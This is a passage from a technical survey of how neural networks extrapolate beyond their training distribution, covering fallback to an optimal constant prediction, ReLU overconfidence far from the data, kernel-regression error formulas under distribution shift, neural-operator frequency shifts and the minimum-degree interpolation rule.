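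Recurrent networks, which predict each value from earlier ones, did better, though their predictions got worse with distance. The best results came from training many small networks, each with its own guess p at the period. Each network received the remainder of x after division by p, along with x itself so that it could fit any overall trend. The method then combined the guesses that had fitted the data best to produce new ones. With the right p, the remainder turns extrapolation of the repeating part into interpolation, as the sin x and cos x inputs did in the experiments by Aguilar and colleagues. But the experimenter still has to assume that the signal repeats and give a range of possible periods.

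### Exact rules and good approximations

Rocha and colleagues argue from successes and failures like these that even a model that closely fits its training data generalizes outside the training distribution only if it computes something "structurally equivalent" to the process that generated the data. They mean that the model's parts, and the way it combines them, correspond to those of the process at every permitted input.

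To extend a function correctly beyond its training range, a network must be able to represent that function, and the training data must distinguish it from the other functions the network can represent. For example, a ReLU network can represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth exactly, but three teeth in the training data don't determine where the other forty-seven go.

For a model with several parts, the criterion predicts which kinds of shift will cause trouble, because an output has the weaknesses of every fitted part that contributes to it. One test used the target 1/r², where r is the distance from the origin, and a group of networks that calculated r exactly and learned only how the output depends on it. At unfamiliar angles, the error was 0.046, about the same as the 0.049 on familiar data. At unfamiliar distances it was 4.88, about twice the 2.42 of ordinary networks. As the design implied,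 the built-in symmetry protected fully against the change in angle but not at all against the change in distance.

In another experiment, the target was sin(x² + y²) and the training points lay between 1 and 2.2 units from the origin. Networks with sine activations reached a training loss about 6 to 120 times smaller than ReLU networks did, but their error at distances from 2.2 to 4 was only about half as large (1.10 to 1.31, against 2.33). A search through possible formulas recovered the target exactly, but only when its list of operations included sine.

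The formula also shows that distance from the data is a poor measure of how hard an input is. Since the target repeats whenever x² + y² grows by 2π, 56.3% of the distant test points have the same correct output as some point in the training region. On average, these points were farther from the training data than the other distant points (1.16 against 0.82 units). A method that lowers confidence in proportion to distance would therefore assign its lowest confidence to many points whose correct outputs follow from the data and the formula.

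The criterion is less helpful for estimating how large an error is. A function with the right form but slightly wrong coefficients is also inexact, yet it can remain useful at any distance from the training range. The table compares the straight continuation of x² with the function 1.01x².

| x | Correct value | Straight line 6x − 9 | Error of the line | Error of 1.01x² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | 10.24 | 10.2 | 0.4% | 1% |
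| 4 | 16 | 15 | 6% | 1% |
| 6 | 36 | 27 | 25% | 1% |
| 10 | 100 | 51 | 49% | 1% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 591 | 94% | 1% |

Near the boundary, the line is more accurate than 1.01x², even though it has the wrong form. Farther out, the line's relative error approaches 100%, while the relative error of 1.01x² stays constant.

Nerem, Chen and colleagues (2025) proved in *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths* that a trained network's error can stay within a fixed percentage of the correct distance, even on graphs outside its training set. They studied graph networks that combine results by taking a minimum, and added a penalty to the loss for every nonzero parameter. The training set must include a particular small collection of simple graphs. If the penalized loss is within a small enough ε of its lowest possible value, the network's outputs on any graph are between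 1 − Mε and 1 + Mε times the correct distances, where M is the number of nodes in the training set that can be reached from a starting node.

The penalty is essential to the proof. Imitating K steps of the Bellman–Ford algorithm requires a minimum number of nonzero parameters, and the training graphs are chosen so that no network can fit them with fewer. A network with nearly the lowest possible loss therefore uses all its nonzero parameters to imitate the algorithm. For a two-layer network that imitates two steps and whose internal networks also have two layers, the theorem's conditions keep the error below 5% on graphs of any size. In experiments, Nerem and colleagues instead penalized the sizes of the parameters, which suits gradient descent better, and the trained networks extrapolated.

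The guarantee covers only the number of steps the network has learned. Two steps find the best route with at most two edges. Longer routes require running the network repeatedly, and the errors can accumulate. If each run can add 1% to the distances, they could be 22% too long after 20 runs.

This result shows that useful extrapolation over unlimited distances doesn't require exact parameters. It doesn't directly contradict the criterion, because Rocha and colleagues count only exact agreement as success. They say that high accuracy on a particular shift would not refute them. The result also supports their observation that a person supplied the essential structure in known successes. Here the designers chose the minimum operation because the Bellman–Ford algorithm uses it.

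Networks can also extrapolate approximately without having the exact rule built in. The GELU network that Rocha and colleagues trained on x² followed the curve tolerably well between −6 and 6, and better than the ReLU and sigmoid networks did. In a more practical example, Kang (2024) notes in *How Graph Neural Network Interatomic Potentials Extrapolate* that graph networks that predict the forces between atoms often work remarkably well on surfaces and on materials without a regular structure, even when trained mostly on crystals. Kang attributes this partly to their ability to capture electrostatic interactions beyond an atom's immediate surroundings. The shift from crystals to surfaces may also be smaller than it looks, since many atoms near a surface still have neighbors arranged much as in a crystal.

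How far a network can extrapolate accurately depends on the target function and the acceptable error. For x², a straight-line continuation stays within 10% of the correct value up to about x = 4.4.

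## Why some networks fall back to a constant prediction

Networks with many inputs, such as image classifiers, often behave quite differently from a small network that continues x² along a straight line. As their inputs become less familiar, their outputs tend to approach one fixed prediction. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, identified this prediction as the optimal constant solution (OCS), the single output that minimizes the average training loss when the network ignores its input:

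f* = the value of f that minimizes (1/N) Σᵢ L(f, yᵢ),

where L is the loss and y₁, …, y_N are the training labels.

The OCS depends on the loss. For squared error, it is the average training label. Most classifiers use cross-entropy, which penalizes a low probability for the correct class. For this loss, the OCS is the frequency of each class in the training data. If 70% of the training images show cats and 30% show dogs, the OCS is "70% cat, 30% dog" for every image. With a Gaussian loss, for which the network predicts both a value and its uncertainty, the OCS is the mean and spread of all the training labels.

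### Evidence from images and text

Kang and colleagues trained networks on eight datasets, including everyday photographs, skin lesions, faces labeled with ages, and Amazon reviews. They tested the networks on shifted data, such as noisy or blurred images, sketches, images from patients in other countries, and reviews by people who weren't in the training data. The image networks were convolutional, and the text network was DistilBERT, a small transformer.

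To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, they trained a simple classifier to tell its inputs from the training inputs. The score is the average probability this classifier gives to the right answer on the test set. It is 0.5 if the two sets look the same and 1 if the classifier can always tell them apart. They then averaged the distance between each of the network's predictions and the OCS. Averaging the predictions first could mislead, because confident guesses spread evenly over the classes would average out to the OCS even though none of them is close to it.

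Predictions came closer to the OCS as the score rose, for all three losses and both types of network. With the Gaussian loss, the predicted uncertainty grew as inputs became less familiar, so the outputs were not simply shrinking toward zero.

The evidence for transformers is weaker than for convolutional networks. It comes only from the Amazon reviews, and Kang and colleagues kept only misclassified reviews in the shifted test set to make the shift larger. Networks are usually less confident when they are wrong, so this selection alone may have brought the predictions closer to the OCS. Kang and colleagues also acknowledge that the score would be high for a test set consisting of one distinctive subset of the training data, even if the network handled it well.

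### How the signal fades

Each layer multiplies its input φ by a weight matrix W and adds a constant bias b. Suppose a layer has W = (2, 0) and b = 0.5. A familiar input with φ = (3, 0) gives 6.5. An unfamiliar input with φ = (0.3, 2.98) has about the same length, but most of it lies in the second component, which W multiplies by zero. It gives 1.1, much closer to the bias. If four layers in a row each halve the signal relative to a familiar input, a sixteenth of it is left.

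Kang and colleagues observed this in networks tested on rotated digits and noisy photographs. As the shift grew, a smaller share of φ lay in the directions that W amplifies most, and Wφ shrank in the later layers. When they set Wφ to zero at a late layer, so that only the biases affected the output, the output was close to the OCS. They found the same pattern in a larger network trained on ImageNet photographs, and in small networks with and without normalization layers.

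The theorem covers the simpler case of deep homogeneous ReLU networks, which have no biases. The networks sort inputs of length at most 1 into two classes, and training takes infinitely small steps until the networks fit all the data. If a smaller network could also fit the data, training favors weight matrices that are close to rank one. A matrix of exactly rank one responds to only one input direction, so an input with no component in that direction produces an output of zero.

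The theorem bounds the average output for inputs that have only a small component in the relevant direction at some layer, but the bound includes a term that doesn't shrink to zero as the network gets deeper, so it doesn't establish how far the output falls. The theorem also doesn't prove that unfamiliar inputs have a small component in that direction. Kang and colleagues hypothesize that they do, because training never adjusts the network to them. This is more plausible in high dimensions. In 512 dimensions, for example, a random vector's component along any given direction is typically only about 4% of its length.

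A separate result shows that if a network's only bias is in its final layer, training makes that bias proportional to the sum of the labels (+1 or −1) of the examples nearest the decision boundary. If those examples are representative, the bias therefore pushes predictions toward the more common class, but the result doesn't determine how large the bias is.

Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025), in *Heads collapse, features stay*, describe how training can erase the signal from unfamiliar classes. Late in training, gradient steps change the features (the values that enter the last layer) only along directions that separate the training classes. Weight decay, which shrinks all parameters slightly at every step, gradually removes the rest. If a new class's average features are perpendicular to the separating directions, they are multiplied by 1 − ηλ at each step, where η is the learning rate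 and λ is the strength of the weight decay. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0001, they halve about every 69,000 steps. In experiments on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs, the average features of classes missing from the current training data had almost no component along the separating directions. Individual images from an unfamiliar class can still produce a strong signal, because only the average has to vanish.

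### High confidence far from the data

An earlier theorem seems to contradict this. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) shows that multiplying almost any input by a large enough number makes a ReLU classifier almost certain of some class. Each class's score eventually continues in a straight line, so the gap between the highest score and the others grows without limit unless two classes have exactly the same slopes.

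With two classes, the probability of the leading class is 1/(1 + e^(−g)), where g is the gap between the scores. A gap of 0.1 gives a probability of 52%. If the gap grows in proportion to the input, multiplying the input by 10 gives 73%, and multiplying it by 70 gives 99.9%.

Hein and colleagues tested this by scaling up images of random noise until the classifier was 99.9% confident. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, and between 8 and 28 for three networks trained on color images. Most of the scaled inputs were no longer valid images, because their pixels exceeded the maximum brightness. The theorem doesn't apply directly to images, because their pixel values are bounded.

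They also measured confidence, the highest probability the network gives any class, on unscaled inputs. The table shows the averages for normally trained networks. For adversarial noise, they started with a noise image whose pixels range from 0 to 1 and changed each pixel by up to 0.3 to maximize the network's confidence.

| Training images | Familiar test images | Other image collections | Noise | Adversarial noise |
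|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 99.1% | 49.2–82.1% | 46.3% | 100% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 98.0% | 72.2–73.2% | 72.0% | 100% |
| Photographs, 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 94.9% | 73.8–80.0% | 82.5% | 100% |
| Photographs, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 75.1% | 53.1–59.2% | 61.4% | 100% |

Confidence fell on all the ordinary unfamiliar images, as expected from the drift toward the OCS, but it stayed far above the 10% for CIFAR-10 and 1% for CIFAR-100 that a complete fallback would give. Nor did confidence always fall as images became less familiar, since the CIFAR-10 network was more confident on noise than on any of the other image collections.

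The two theorems are compatible because they concern different changes to the input. Corrupting an image or changing its style mainly changes the direction of its internal representation, while scaling the image changes the representation's length. A ReLU network without biases doubles its output when its input doubles. If an input in an unfamiliar direction produces only 1% of the usual output, multiplying that input by 10,000 still produces 100 times the usual output. The theorem by Kang and colleagues excludes this case by limiting the length of the inputs.

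Rocha and colleagues reconcile the findings partly by pointing out that probabilities can't grow without limit and that normalization layers keep signals bounded. But a bounded output doesn't have to be near the OCS, since a probability of 100% for one class is also bounded. Similarly, Ziomek and Whittle's layer-normalization theorem rules out unlimited growth but doesn't determine where the output settles.

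Hein and colleagues proved that the predictions of radial basis function networks, an older design, approach equal probabilities for all classes far from the training data. These networks add up bumps centered on the training points, so every class's score approaches zero far from all of them. When some classes are more common than others in the training data, this constant prediction differs from the OCS.

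### Exceptions to the trend

If the output depends on how strongly an input excites the network's learned directions, the network should not fall back to a constant prediction on unfamiliar inputs that excite those directions strongly. Adversarial inputs, which are altered to mislead a network, seem to work this way. Kang and colleagues shifted each pixel of some digit images slightly in the direction that increased the loss. The altered images produced larger internal signals than the originals, and the predictions moved away from the OCS.

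A similar thing happened without an adversary. When Kang and colleagues blurred photographs of faces, a network's age predictions moved toward the OCS. When they added impulse noise (scattered corrupted pixels), the predictions moved away from the OCS, toward higher ages. They suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. We therefore need to know which features a network uses, as well as how unfamiliar the input is, to predict which way its output will move.

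Averages also hide individual failures. *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* (2026) reports that standard image classifiers still make some highly confident predictions on clearly unfamiliar inputs. Small features don't always indicate unfamiliarity, either. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) examines a detector that measures how far an input's features lie from those of the training classes. Halving the features of unfamiliar images caused the detector to accept all of them as familiar. This is evidence against treating small features as a warning sign in every model, though it doesn't show what the classifier would predict for those images.

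Realistic shifts may also be too mild for results about very distant inputs to apply. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) studied TabPFN and a similar model for tabular data by briefly retraining part of each model to contradict its own predictions on new data while staying correct on known examples. In theory, these goals interfere less when the model's internal representations of the new data are nearly perpendicular to those of the known examples. The goals interfered less for shifted data on nine of ten datasets, but none of the ten shifts was large enough to meet the condition of the paper's theorem.

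### Choosing a safe default

Since the OCS depends on the loss, a designer can try to make it a cautious action. Kang and colleagues tested this on four image datasets with a task in which a correct label earned 1 point, a wrong label cost 4, and abstaining earned 0. One network learned to predict the points for each option and then chose the highest. With ten equally common classes, the average for any label is

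0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5,

which is worse than the 0 for abstaining. As the images became less familiar, the network abstained more often. A standard classifier, which had no training examples where abstaining was correct, almost never did. The two earned similar scores on familiar images, but the reward-predicting network did increasingly better as the shift grew.

A standard classifier could also abstain whenever its confidence was low. Labeling an image has a positive expected reward only if the probability p of being right satisfies p − 4(1 − p) > 0, or p > 80%. Kang and colleagues used this rule as an upper bound, after adjusting the classifier's confidence with data from the shifted test set. The reward-predicting network came fairly close to this bound without using that data.

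The same scoring can produce a dangerous default if the classes are unbalanced. Suppose 85% of the scans used to train a medical system are healthy. Always answering "healthy" then scores 0.85 − 0.15 × 4 = 0.25 on average, more than abstaining, so a system that falls back to the OCS would declare an unfamiliar scan healthy. For squared error, the OCS is the average of the training targets, which can also be harmful. If half the drivers in a training set steer left around an obstacle and half steer right, the OCS is to drive straight into it. A predictable default makes a system safer only if the default is harmless in the situations that trigger it.

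Designers can also directly train a network to fall back to a constant prediction. Hein and colleagues added noise images to the training data and trained the network to give every class the same probability on these images and on worst-case alterations of them. This cut the CIFAR-10 network's confidence on noise from 82.5% to 10%. Confidence also fell on photographs of house numbers, from 80.0% to 26.3%, but it hardly changed on the three other image collections. On CIFAR-100 photographs, for example, it stayed at 76.4%.

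Language models show related behavior. For a model that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), the OCS is the overall frequency of each token. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) reports that such models' predictions tend to be closer to these frequencies when the models are less confident. It also identifies individual neurons that push the output toward or away from these frequencies, so part of the effect may be learned and not just the result of a weaker signal.

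Further training can change the default. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B on trivia questions. When they labeled the questions it couldn't answer with "I don't know", it gave that response more often as new questions became less familiar. When they gave the same number of "I don't know" labels to randomly chosen questions, its use of the phrase no longer depended on familiarity. The default came from the examples that were unfamiliar to the model, not from the training data as a whole. Kang and colleagues leave open what happens with partly familiar questions, which are common in practice.

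Reward models, which score another model's answers during training, can also have harmful defaults. If the answers that a reward model can't verify mostly have high scores in its training data, it learns to give high scores to unfamiliar claims, and the model it trains may then learn to invent facts. Kang, Wallace and colleagues avoided this by training a reward model on answers from the language model it was built on. That model's answers on unfamiliar topics were mostly wrong, so they had low scores. In biographies written by models trained with this reward model, 64% of the stated facts were true, compared with 53% for a standard reward model. In plot summaries, the figures were 80% and 54%.

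## Calculating the error after a known shift in inputs

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Kernel Regression* (Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2021) derives a general formula for the average squared error of kernel regression, which very wide neural networks approximate. The formula covers cases where the training and test inputs come from different distributions but the correct labeling stays the same.

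### What the learner keeps of each pattern

Kernel regression picks the function f that minimizes

Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² + δ · Σₖ cₖ²/ηₖ.

The first sum measures the errors on the training examples. The second is a penalty, where cₖ is the amount of eigenfunction k in f and ηₖ is its eigenvalue (λₖ in the earlier formulas, where η was the learning rate). The ridge δ sets the strength of this penalty, which for the same cₖ is larger when the eigenvalue is smaller.

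Suppose that the P training examples represented the training distribution perfectly. Eigenfunctions are uncorrelated under that distribution, and by convention their squares average 1, so the first sum would equal P · Σₖ (cₖ − aₖ)², where aₖ is the amount of eigenfunction k in the target. We could then choose each cₖ separately, and setting the derivative to zero would give

cₖ = aₖ · Pηₖ / (Pηₖ + δ).

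In a real, random sample, the eigenfunctions are not exactly uncorrelated. Canatar and colleagues found that the learned function, averaged over all possible samples, still has this form, but with a larger number κ in place of δ:

cₖ = aₖ · Pηₖ / (Pηₖ + κ), where κ = δ + Σₖ κηₖ / (Pηₖ + κ).

A pattern with Pηₖ much smaller than κ adds about ηₖ to κ, so patterns that the learner can't yet learn act as extra ridge. If δ is zero and κ is not, the second equation implies that the learned fractions Pηₖ/(Pηₖ + κ) add up to exactly P. A hundred examples are then enough to learn a hundred patterns completely, or a larger number partially. Patterns with large eigenvalues are learned first as the number of examples grows, just as they are in gradient descent as training time grows.

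### The overlap matrix

On average, the learner misses an amount rₖ = aₖκ/(Pηₖ + κ) of eigenfunction φₖ. Its average error at input x is the sum of all the rₖφₖ(x). Squaring this sum and averaging over the test inputs gives

Σⱼ Σₖ rⱼ rₖ Oⱼₖ, where Oⱼₖ is the average of φⱼ(x)φₖ(x) over the test distribution.

The table of these averages is the overlap matrix. Each diagonal entry measures how much an error in one pattern alone counts under the test distribution. The other entries determine whether errors in two patterns tend to reinforce or cancel each other. Without a shift, the diagonal entries are 1 and the others are 0, so two patterns that each have an unlearned part of 0.5 give an error of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. If a shift leaves the diagonal alone but changes their overlap, O₁₂, to 0.8, the error rises to 0.9. If O₁₂ becomes −0.8 instead, the error falls to 0.1.

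The learned function also varies from one training set to another, which adds a second term to the error:

γ′/(1 − γ) · (σ² + Σₖ rₖ²), with γ = P · Σₖ ηₖ²/(Pηₖ + κ)².

σ² is the variance of the label noise, and γ′ is the sum γ with each term multiplied by the diagonal entry Oₖₖ.

In a simple case, the kernel has only two eigenfunctions, with eigenvalues 1 and 0.01, and the target contains one unit of each, without noise. With 100 examples and a ridge of 0.985, κ is about 1, because 0.985 + 1/101 + 0.01/2 ≈ 1. The learner misses 1/101, or about 0.01, of the first eigenfunction and half of the second.

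For example, the patterns could be the waves √2 cos θ and √2 cos 10θ on a circle. Their eigenvalues have this ratio if they fall as the inverse square of the frequency. The square of the fast wave ranges from 0 to 2 and averages 1 over the circle. Test inputs clustered near the fast wave's crests and troughs can raise this average to 1.8, and inputs clustered near its zero crossings can lower it to 0.2. If the clusters are evenly spaced around the circle, the other entries of the overlap matrix don't change.

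| Test inputs | Weight of the fast wave | Error with 100 examples | Error with 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as training | 1 | 0.25 | 0.008 |
| Near crests and troughs | 1.8 | 0.45 | 0.015 |
| Near zero crossings | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.002 |

Nearly all of the error comes from the fast wave. With 100 examples, it contributes 0.5² times its weight, while the slow wave contributes 0.0001 and variation between training sets contributes less than 0.004. Doubling the slow wave's weight alone would add less than 0.003 to the error. A shift therefore increases the error most when it gives more weight to patterns that the learner has only partly learned, and reduces the error when it takes weight away from them.

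### Tests on handwritten digits

Canatar and colleagues tested the formula on 1,000 MNIST images of eights and nines, with labels of 1 and −1. They used ReLU networks with three layers of 2,000 units, along with the corresponding neural tangent kernel. They drew training sets uniformly from the 1,000 images. To find shifts that would help or hurt, they adjusted the probability of each test image by gradient descent or ascent on the error predicted by the formula.

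The trained networks' errors closely matched the predicted curves and were lower than usual under the helpful shift and higher under the harmful one. The images given high probability by one shift were given low probability by the other. As the optimization continued, each distribution concentrated increasingly on a single image. The predicted error is an average over test inputs, so it is lowest when the test distribution consists entirely of the input with the smallest error. The helpful shift therefore lowered the error by making the test easier, without improving the network.

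They also kept the test distribution uniform and searched for the best distribution of training images. For a training set of 30 images, the distribution they found gave more weight to images near the center of their class, which look like typical eights and nines. Training on these images reduced the error on the uniform test set, again as the formula predicted. But a distribution that was best for a small training set could be worse than uniform sampling for a larger one, because it was concentrated on about as many images as the small set would contain, and further samples added little new information.

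In both experiments, every test image could also appear in training, so only the frequency of each image changed, which is the mildest kind of shift. Another test added noisy images that a kernel learner had misclassified and that could not appear in training. Canatar and colleagues searched for harmful and helpful test distributions, and the harmful ones assigned these images considerably higher probabilities.

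### Shifts beyond the training range

The formula also applies to inputs outside the training support if the target continues there as a combination of the same eigenfunctions. The output of a ReLU network without bias terms scales in proportion to its input, so if all training inputs lie at distance R from the origin and all test inputs at distance S, the overlap matrix has S²/R² on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Doubling the distance therefore quadruples the squared error, assuming the target doubles too. If the correct output depended only on an input's direction, even a perfectly trained network would output twice the correct value at twice the distance.

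For linear regression on a linear target, Canatar and colleagues found that predicting beyond the training range is no harder than predicting within it, apart from this growth in error with distance. Predicting beyond the range was much harder for nonlinear targets. In one test, they gave the learner a limited set of cosine-based features and a target made from waves of the same kind. With training inputs spread evenly over an interval, the learner matched the target within that interval once it had one example per feature. Matching the target outside the interval took about 250 examples per feature.

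On a short interval, many combinations of waves look almost the same. The differences between them have eigenvalues close to zero, so learning them takes an enormous number of examples. But four examples per feature were enough when the training distribution was bell-shaped. Such a distribution has no edge, so even a narrow one occasionally produces an input far from its center.

The learner never acquires patterns with an eigenvalue of exactly zero, which occur when the kernel can't express the pattern or the training inputs don't vary in the relevant direction. If the fast wave in the two-pattern example had an eigenvalue of zero, the error would be at least 1 without a shift, 1.8 near the crests and troughs, and 0.2 near the zero crossings, however many examples there were. When the training inputs do vary along a pattern that the kernel can't express, the pattern also acts like noise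 in the labels and interferes with learning the others.

Accepting such an irreducible error can still lower the total error when data are scarce. Canatar and colleagues constructed a linear target that depended strongly on 40 input directions and only weakly on about 20 more. With fewer than 60 examples, training on inputs that varied only in the 40 strong directions gave a lower error than training on inputs that varied in all 60. With more examples, varying all 60 was better, because a model can't learn the weak directions from inputs that don't vary in them.

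### What the formula needs to know

Unlabeled test inputs and the kernel's eigenfunctions are enough to estimate the overlap matrix, but calculating the amounts aₖ requires knowing the target. Lavie and Ringel (2024), in *Demystifying Spectral Bias on Real-World Data*, call predictions of this type "omniscient" and point out that the eigenfunctions are very hard to find on real data, even for someone who knows the target and the distribution.

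Judging the learned function on an idealized distribution, for which the eigenfunctions are easy to find, avoids having to find them for the real data. This gives a lower bound on the number of examples needed to learn a pattern. Suppose the target is a pattern with an eigenvalue of 0.000001 under the idealized distribution, its square averages 1 on both that distribution and the training data, and the ridge is 1. Recovering 90% of the pattern, as judged on the idealized distribution, then takes at least 900,000 examples. The bound can be used to predict that a learner with fewer examples will fail, but it doesn't guarantee that one with more will succeed.

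Lavie and Ringel illustrate the difference between the two distributions with parity, the product of many inputs that are each +1 or −1. If the number of inputs is even and they are all equal in each training example, the product is always 1 in the training data. A learner can fit these data perfectly by always answering 1, but it would be wrong on half of all possible inputs.

The eigenfunctions are simpler to estimate for many image datasets. In *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*, Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025) found that the eigenfunctions for these datasets closely resemble Hermite polynomials, a standard family of polynomials suited to bell-shaped data. Each eigenvalue is approximately the product of the data's variances along the directions the polynomial involves, times a constant that depends on the polynomial's degree. If the variances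 along two directions are 0.5 and 0.1, for example, the polynomial that multiplies the coordinates along them has an eigenvalue proportional to 0.05. Karkada and colleagues used this approximation to predict errors on new images from the training distribution of three image collections, including ImageNet, based on the data's covariances and a polynomial description of the labels. For shifted inputs, one could in principle estimate the overlap matrix by averaging products of the same polynomials over the test inputs.

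Canatar and colleagues derive their formula using the replica method from statistical physics, which isn't fully rigorous because it calculates an average for a whole number n of copies of a system and then treats n as if it could shrink to zero. Later work supports the result. *A non-asymptotic theory of Kernel Ridge Regression* (2024) proves the same formula for the case without a shift and bounds how far the actual error can be from it. For ridge regression, *Risk and cross validation in ridge regression with correlated samples* (2024) gives an error formula for test inputs whose covariance differs from that of the training inputs.

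A shift can also change the best ridge value, δ. Patil, Du and Tibshirani proved in *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (2024) that the best value can be negative. This may be because unlearned patterns already act as extra ridge, which a negative δ partly offsets. The paper also proves that with the best ridge, more data doesn't increase the expected error after a shift.

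The formula predicts the average error over training sets and test inputs, so a low predicted error doesn't rule out large errors on particular inputs. Considering every possible shift wouldn't give a useful worst case either, because the worst distribution would contain only the input with the largest error. Canatar and colleagues suggest extending the theory to a limited set of test distributions instead.

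The theory also assumes a fixed kernel, but two results suggest that some of its predictions still hold when networks learn features. Karkada and colleagues found that such networks still learn the Hermite polynomials in the predicted order. The other result comes from *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, 2026), which studied models that must infer a rule from examples in their input.

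In one test, each input contained seven solved examples of a linear rule and one unsolved case. The training data used only 16 different rules, and the test used new ones. The theory predicted that as the number of training inputs grew, the error on the 16 rules would fall steadily, while the error on new rules would fall and then rise. At first, the learner relies on the average of the training rules. It then learns simple patterns that work for almost any linear rule, and finally more complicated patterns that shift its answers toward the nearest of the 16. Kernel experiments with up to 50,000 training inputs matched the predictions.

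The best answer depends on whether someone knows that only 16 rules exist or expects any linear rule, so the shift here changes the correct labeling as well as the inputs. More data then bring the learner closer to the wrong target. Turnbull and Simon found related behavior in transformers, which do learn features. The transformers memorized the training rules much later when the rules' coefficients followed a bell curve more closely, even with the same number of rules.

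### Frequency shifts in neural operators

Neural operators map functions to functions, so a shift can be a change in the frequencies the input functions contain. According to worst-case theory, learning an operator can require an enormous number of samples, but for a particular equation we may be able to calculate the error directly.

Dong and Cheng (2026), in *Predicting Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Operators via Observable Spectral Error Decomposition*, did this for the Poisson equation on a square with repeating edges. To solve the equation exactly, one divides each wave in the input by a number λ that grows as the square of the wave's frequency. Their model learns a function h(λ) to use in place of 1/λ. If f_λ is the amount of the corresponding wave in the input, the squared error, measured on the slopes of the solution, is exactly

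Σ λ · (1/λ − h(λ))² · f_λ².

As in the kernel formula, the error depends on how badly the model has learned each pattern and how much of that pattern the test input contains. Dong and Cheng trained the model on frequencies up to 12, then tested it on different mixtures of these frequencies and on inputs with added frequencies up to 28. For each kind of test, they measured how strongly the actual error correlated with quantities they could calculate without solving the equation.

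| Test inputs | Quantity used to predict the error | Correlation with actual error |
|---|---|---|
| Same as training | Size of the input × largest mismatch in the trained band | 0.980 |
| Higher frequencies added | Size of the part inside the band × largest mismatch | 0.314 |
| Higher frequencies added | Size of the part outside the band | 0.940 |
| New mixtures inside the band | Size of the input × mismatch weighted by its frequencies | 1.000 |

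These correlations are less impressive than they look. The largest mismatch is a single number for the whole model, so the first correlation shows only that larger inputs had larger errors. The correlation in the last row is perfect because the predictor is the error formula itself. If Dong and Cheng had applied the formula to all frequencies, it would have given the exact error for the added high frequencies too. The contrast between the two middle rows is more informative. It shows that once the inputs contained unfamiliar frequencies, the model's accuracy inside the trained band was a poor predictor of its total error.

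Even a shift inside the band changed the error substantially. Relative to the size of the input, the error was about 0.18 for the training mixture, 0.07 when the inputs contained mostly low frequencies, and 0.19 when they contained mostly high ones. However, an input's average frequency had almost no correlation with its error.

The calculation is possible because the exact solution of the Poisson equation treats each wave separately and the model has the same structure. Most neural operators mix frequencies in ways that don't allow this calculation. In *Frequency Bias and OOD Generalization in Neural Operators*, Xie and Luo (2026) tested two common designs on a wave travelling through a material where its speed varies from place to place. Given the wave's initial shape and its speed at each point, the models had to predict its shape at a fixed later time. In training, the initial shapes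 contained only low frequencies.

The Fourier neural operator (FNO) applies learned weights to a fixed number of the lowest frequencies in each layer. DeepONet builds its output from learned basis functions and has no fixed frequency cutoff. The FNO was more accurate than DeepONet on familiar inputs. On initial shapes with unseen high frequencies, the FNO's error rose sharply, while DeepONet's rose more gradually.

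An obvious explanation is that the FNO retained too few frequencies, so Xie and Luo varied this number. The errors below are relative to the size of the correct solution.

| Frequencies retained | Error on familiar inputs | Error on unseen frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.21 | 1.30 |
| 16 | 0.20 | 1.36 |
| 32 | 0.24 | 1.47 |

All three versions did worse on the unseen frequencies than a model that outputs zero everywhere, which would have an error of 1. Their errors were also spread across the middle and high frequencies, not just the highest ones. Xie and Luo used a single random seed, so the increase from 1.30 to 1.47 could be partly due to chance, but there is no sign that extra capacity helped.

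Xie and Luo attribute this to the training data, which don't determine how the model should treat the additional frequencies. In the simplest case, a weight that multiplies a frequency absent from every training input keeps its random starting value. Retaining more frequencies adds more such weights, which affect the output only when a test input contains the missing frequencies.

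## Predicting answers on unseen combinations of inputs

If some combinations of yes/no inputs never occur in training, functions of those inputs raise a problem similar to that of missing frequencies. For these functions, however, a rule often predicts a network's answers on the missing combinations.

### Degree as a discrete frequency

Write each yes/no input as +1 or −1. Every function of such inputs is a weighted sum of products of the inputs. The majority vote of three voters, for example, is

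(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃)/2.

If all three vote +1, this gives (3 − 1)/2 = 1. If one switches to −1, it gives (1 + 1)/2 = 1. We find the weight on each product by multiplying the function by that product and averaging over all possible inputs, much as in Fourier decomposition on a circle.

The degree of a product is the number of variables in it, and it corresponds to frequency. If we flip one of d inputs at random, a product of k inputs changes sign with probability k/d, so high-degree products vary quickly. Parity, the product of all the inputs, changes sign at every flip.

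Theory also links high degree to difficulty in learning. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) studies transformers, the networks behind most language models, and gives an upper bound on the gap between their error on training examples and their error on new examples from the same distribution. The bound grows with the cube of the target's degree.

### The minimum-degree rule

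*Learning to Reason with Neural Networks* (2022) proposed that networks learn low-degree products first, and that this determines what they learn when one input variable never changes during training. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues developed the idea into a general rule in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*. Under this rule, a network trained on every input from one part of the input space and none from the rest learns the minimum-degree interpolator.

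Among the functions that fit the data, it is the one with the smallest sum of squared weights on the highest-degree products. If several functions tie, it is the one with the smallest sum at the next degree down, and so on. There is always exactly one such function, because if two tied at every degree, their average would also fit the data and would have a smaller sum at some degree.

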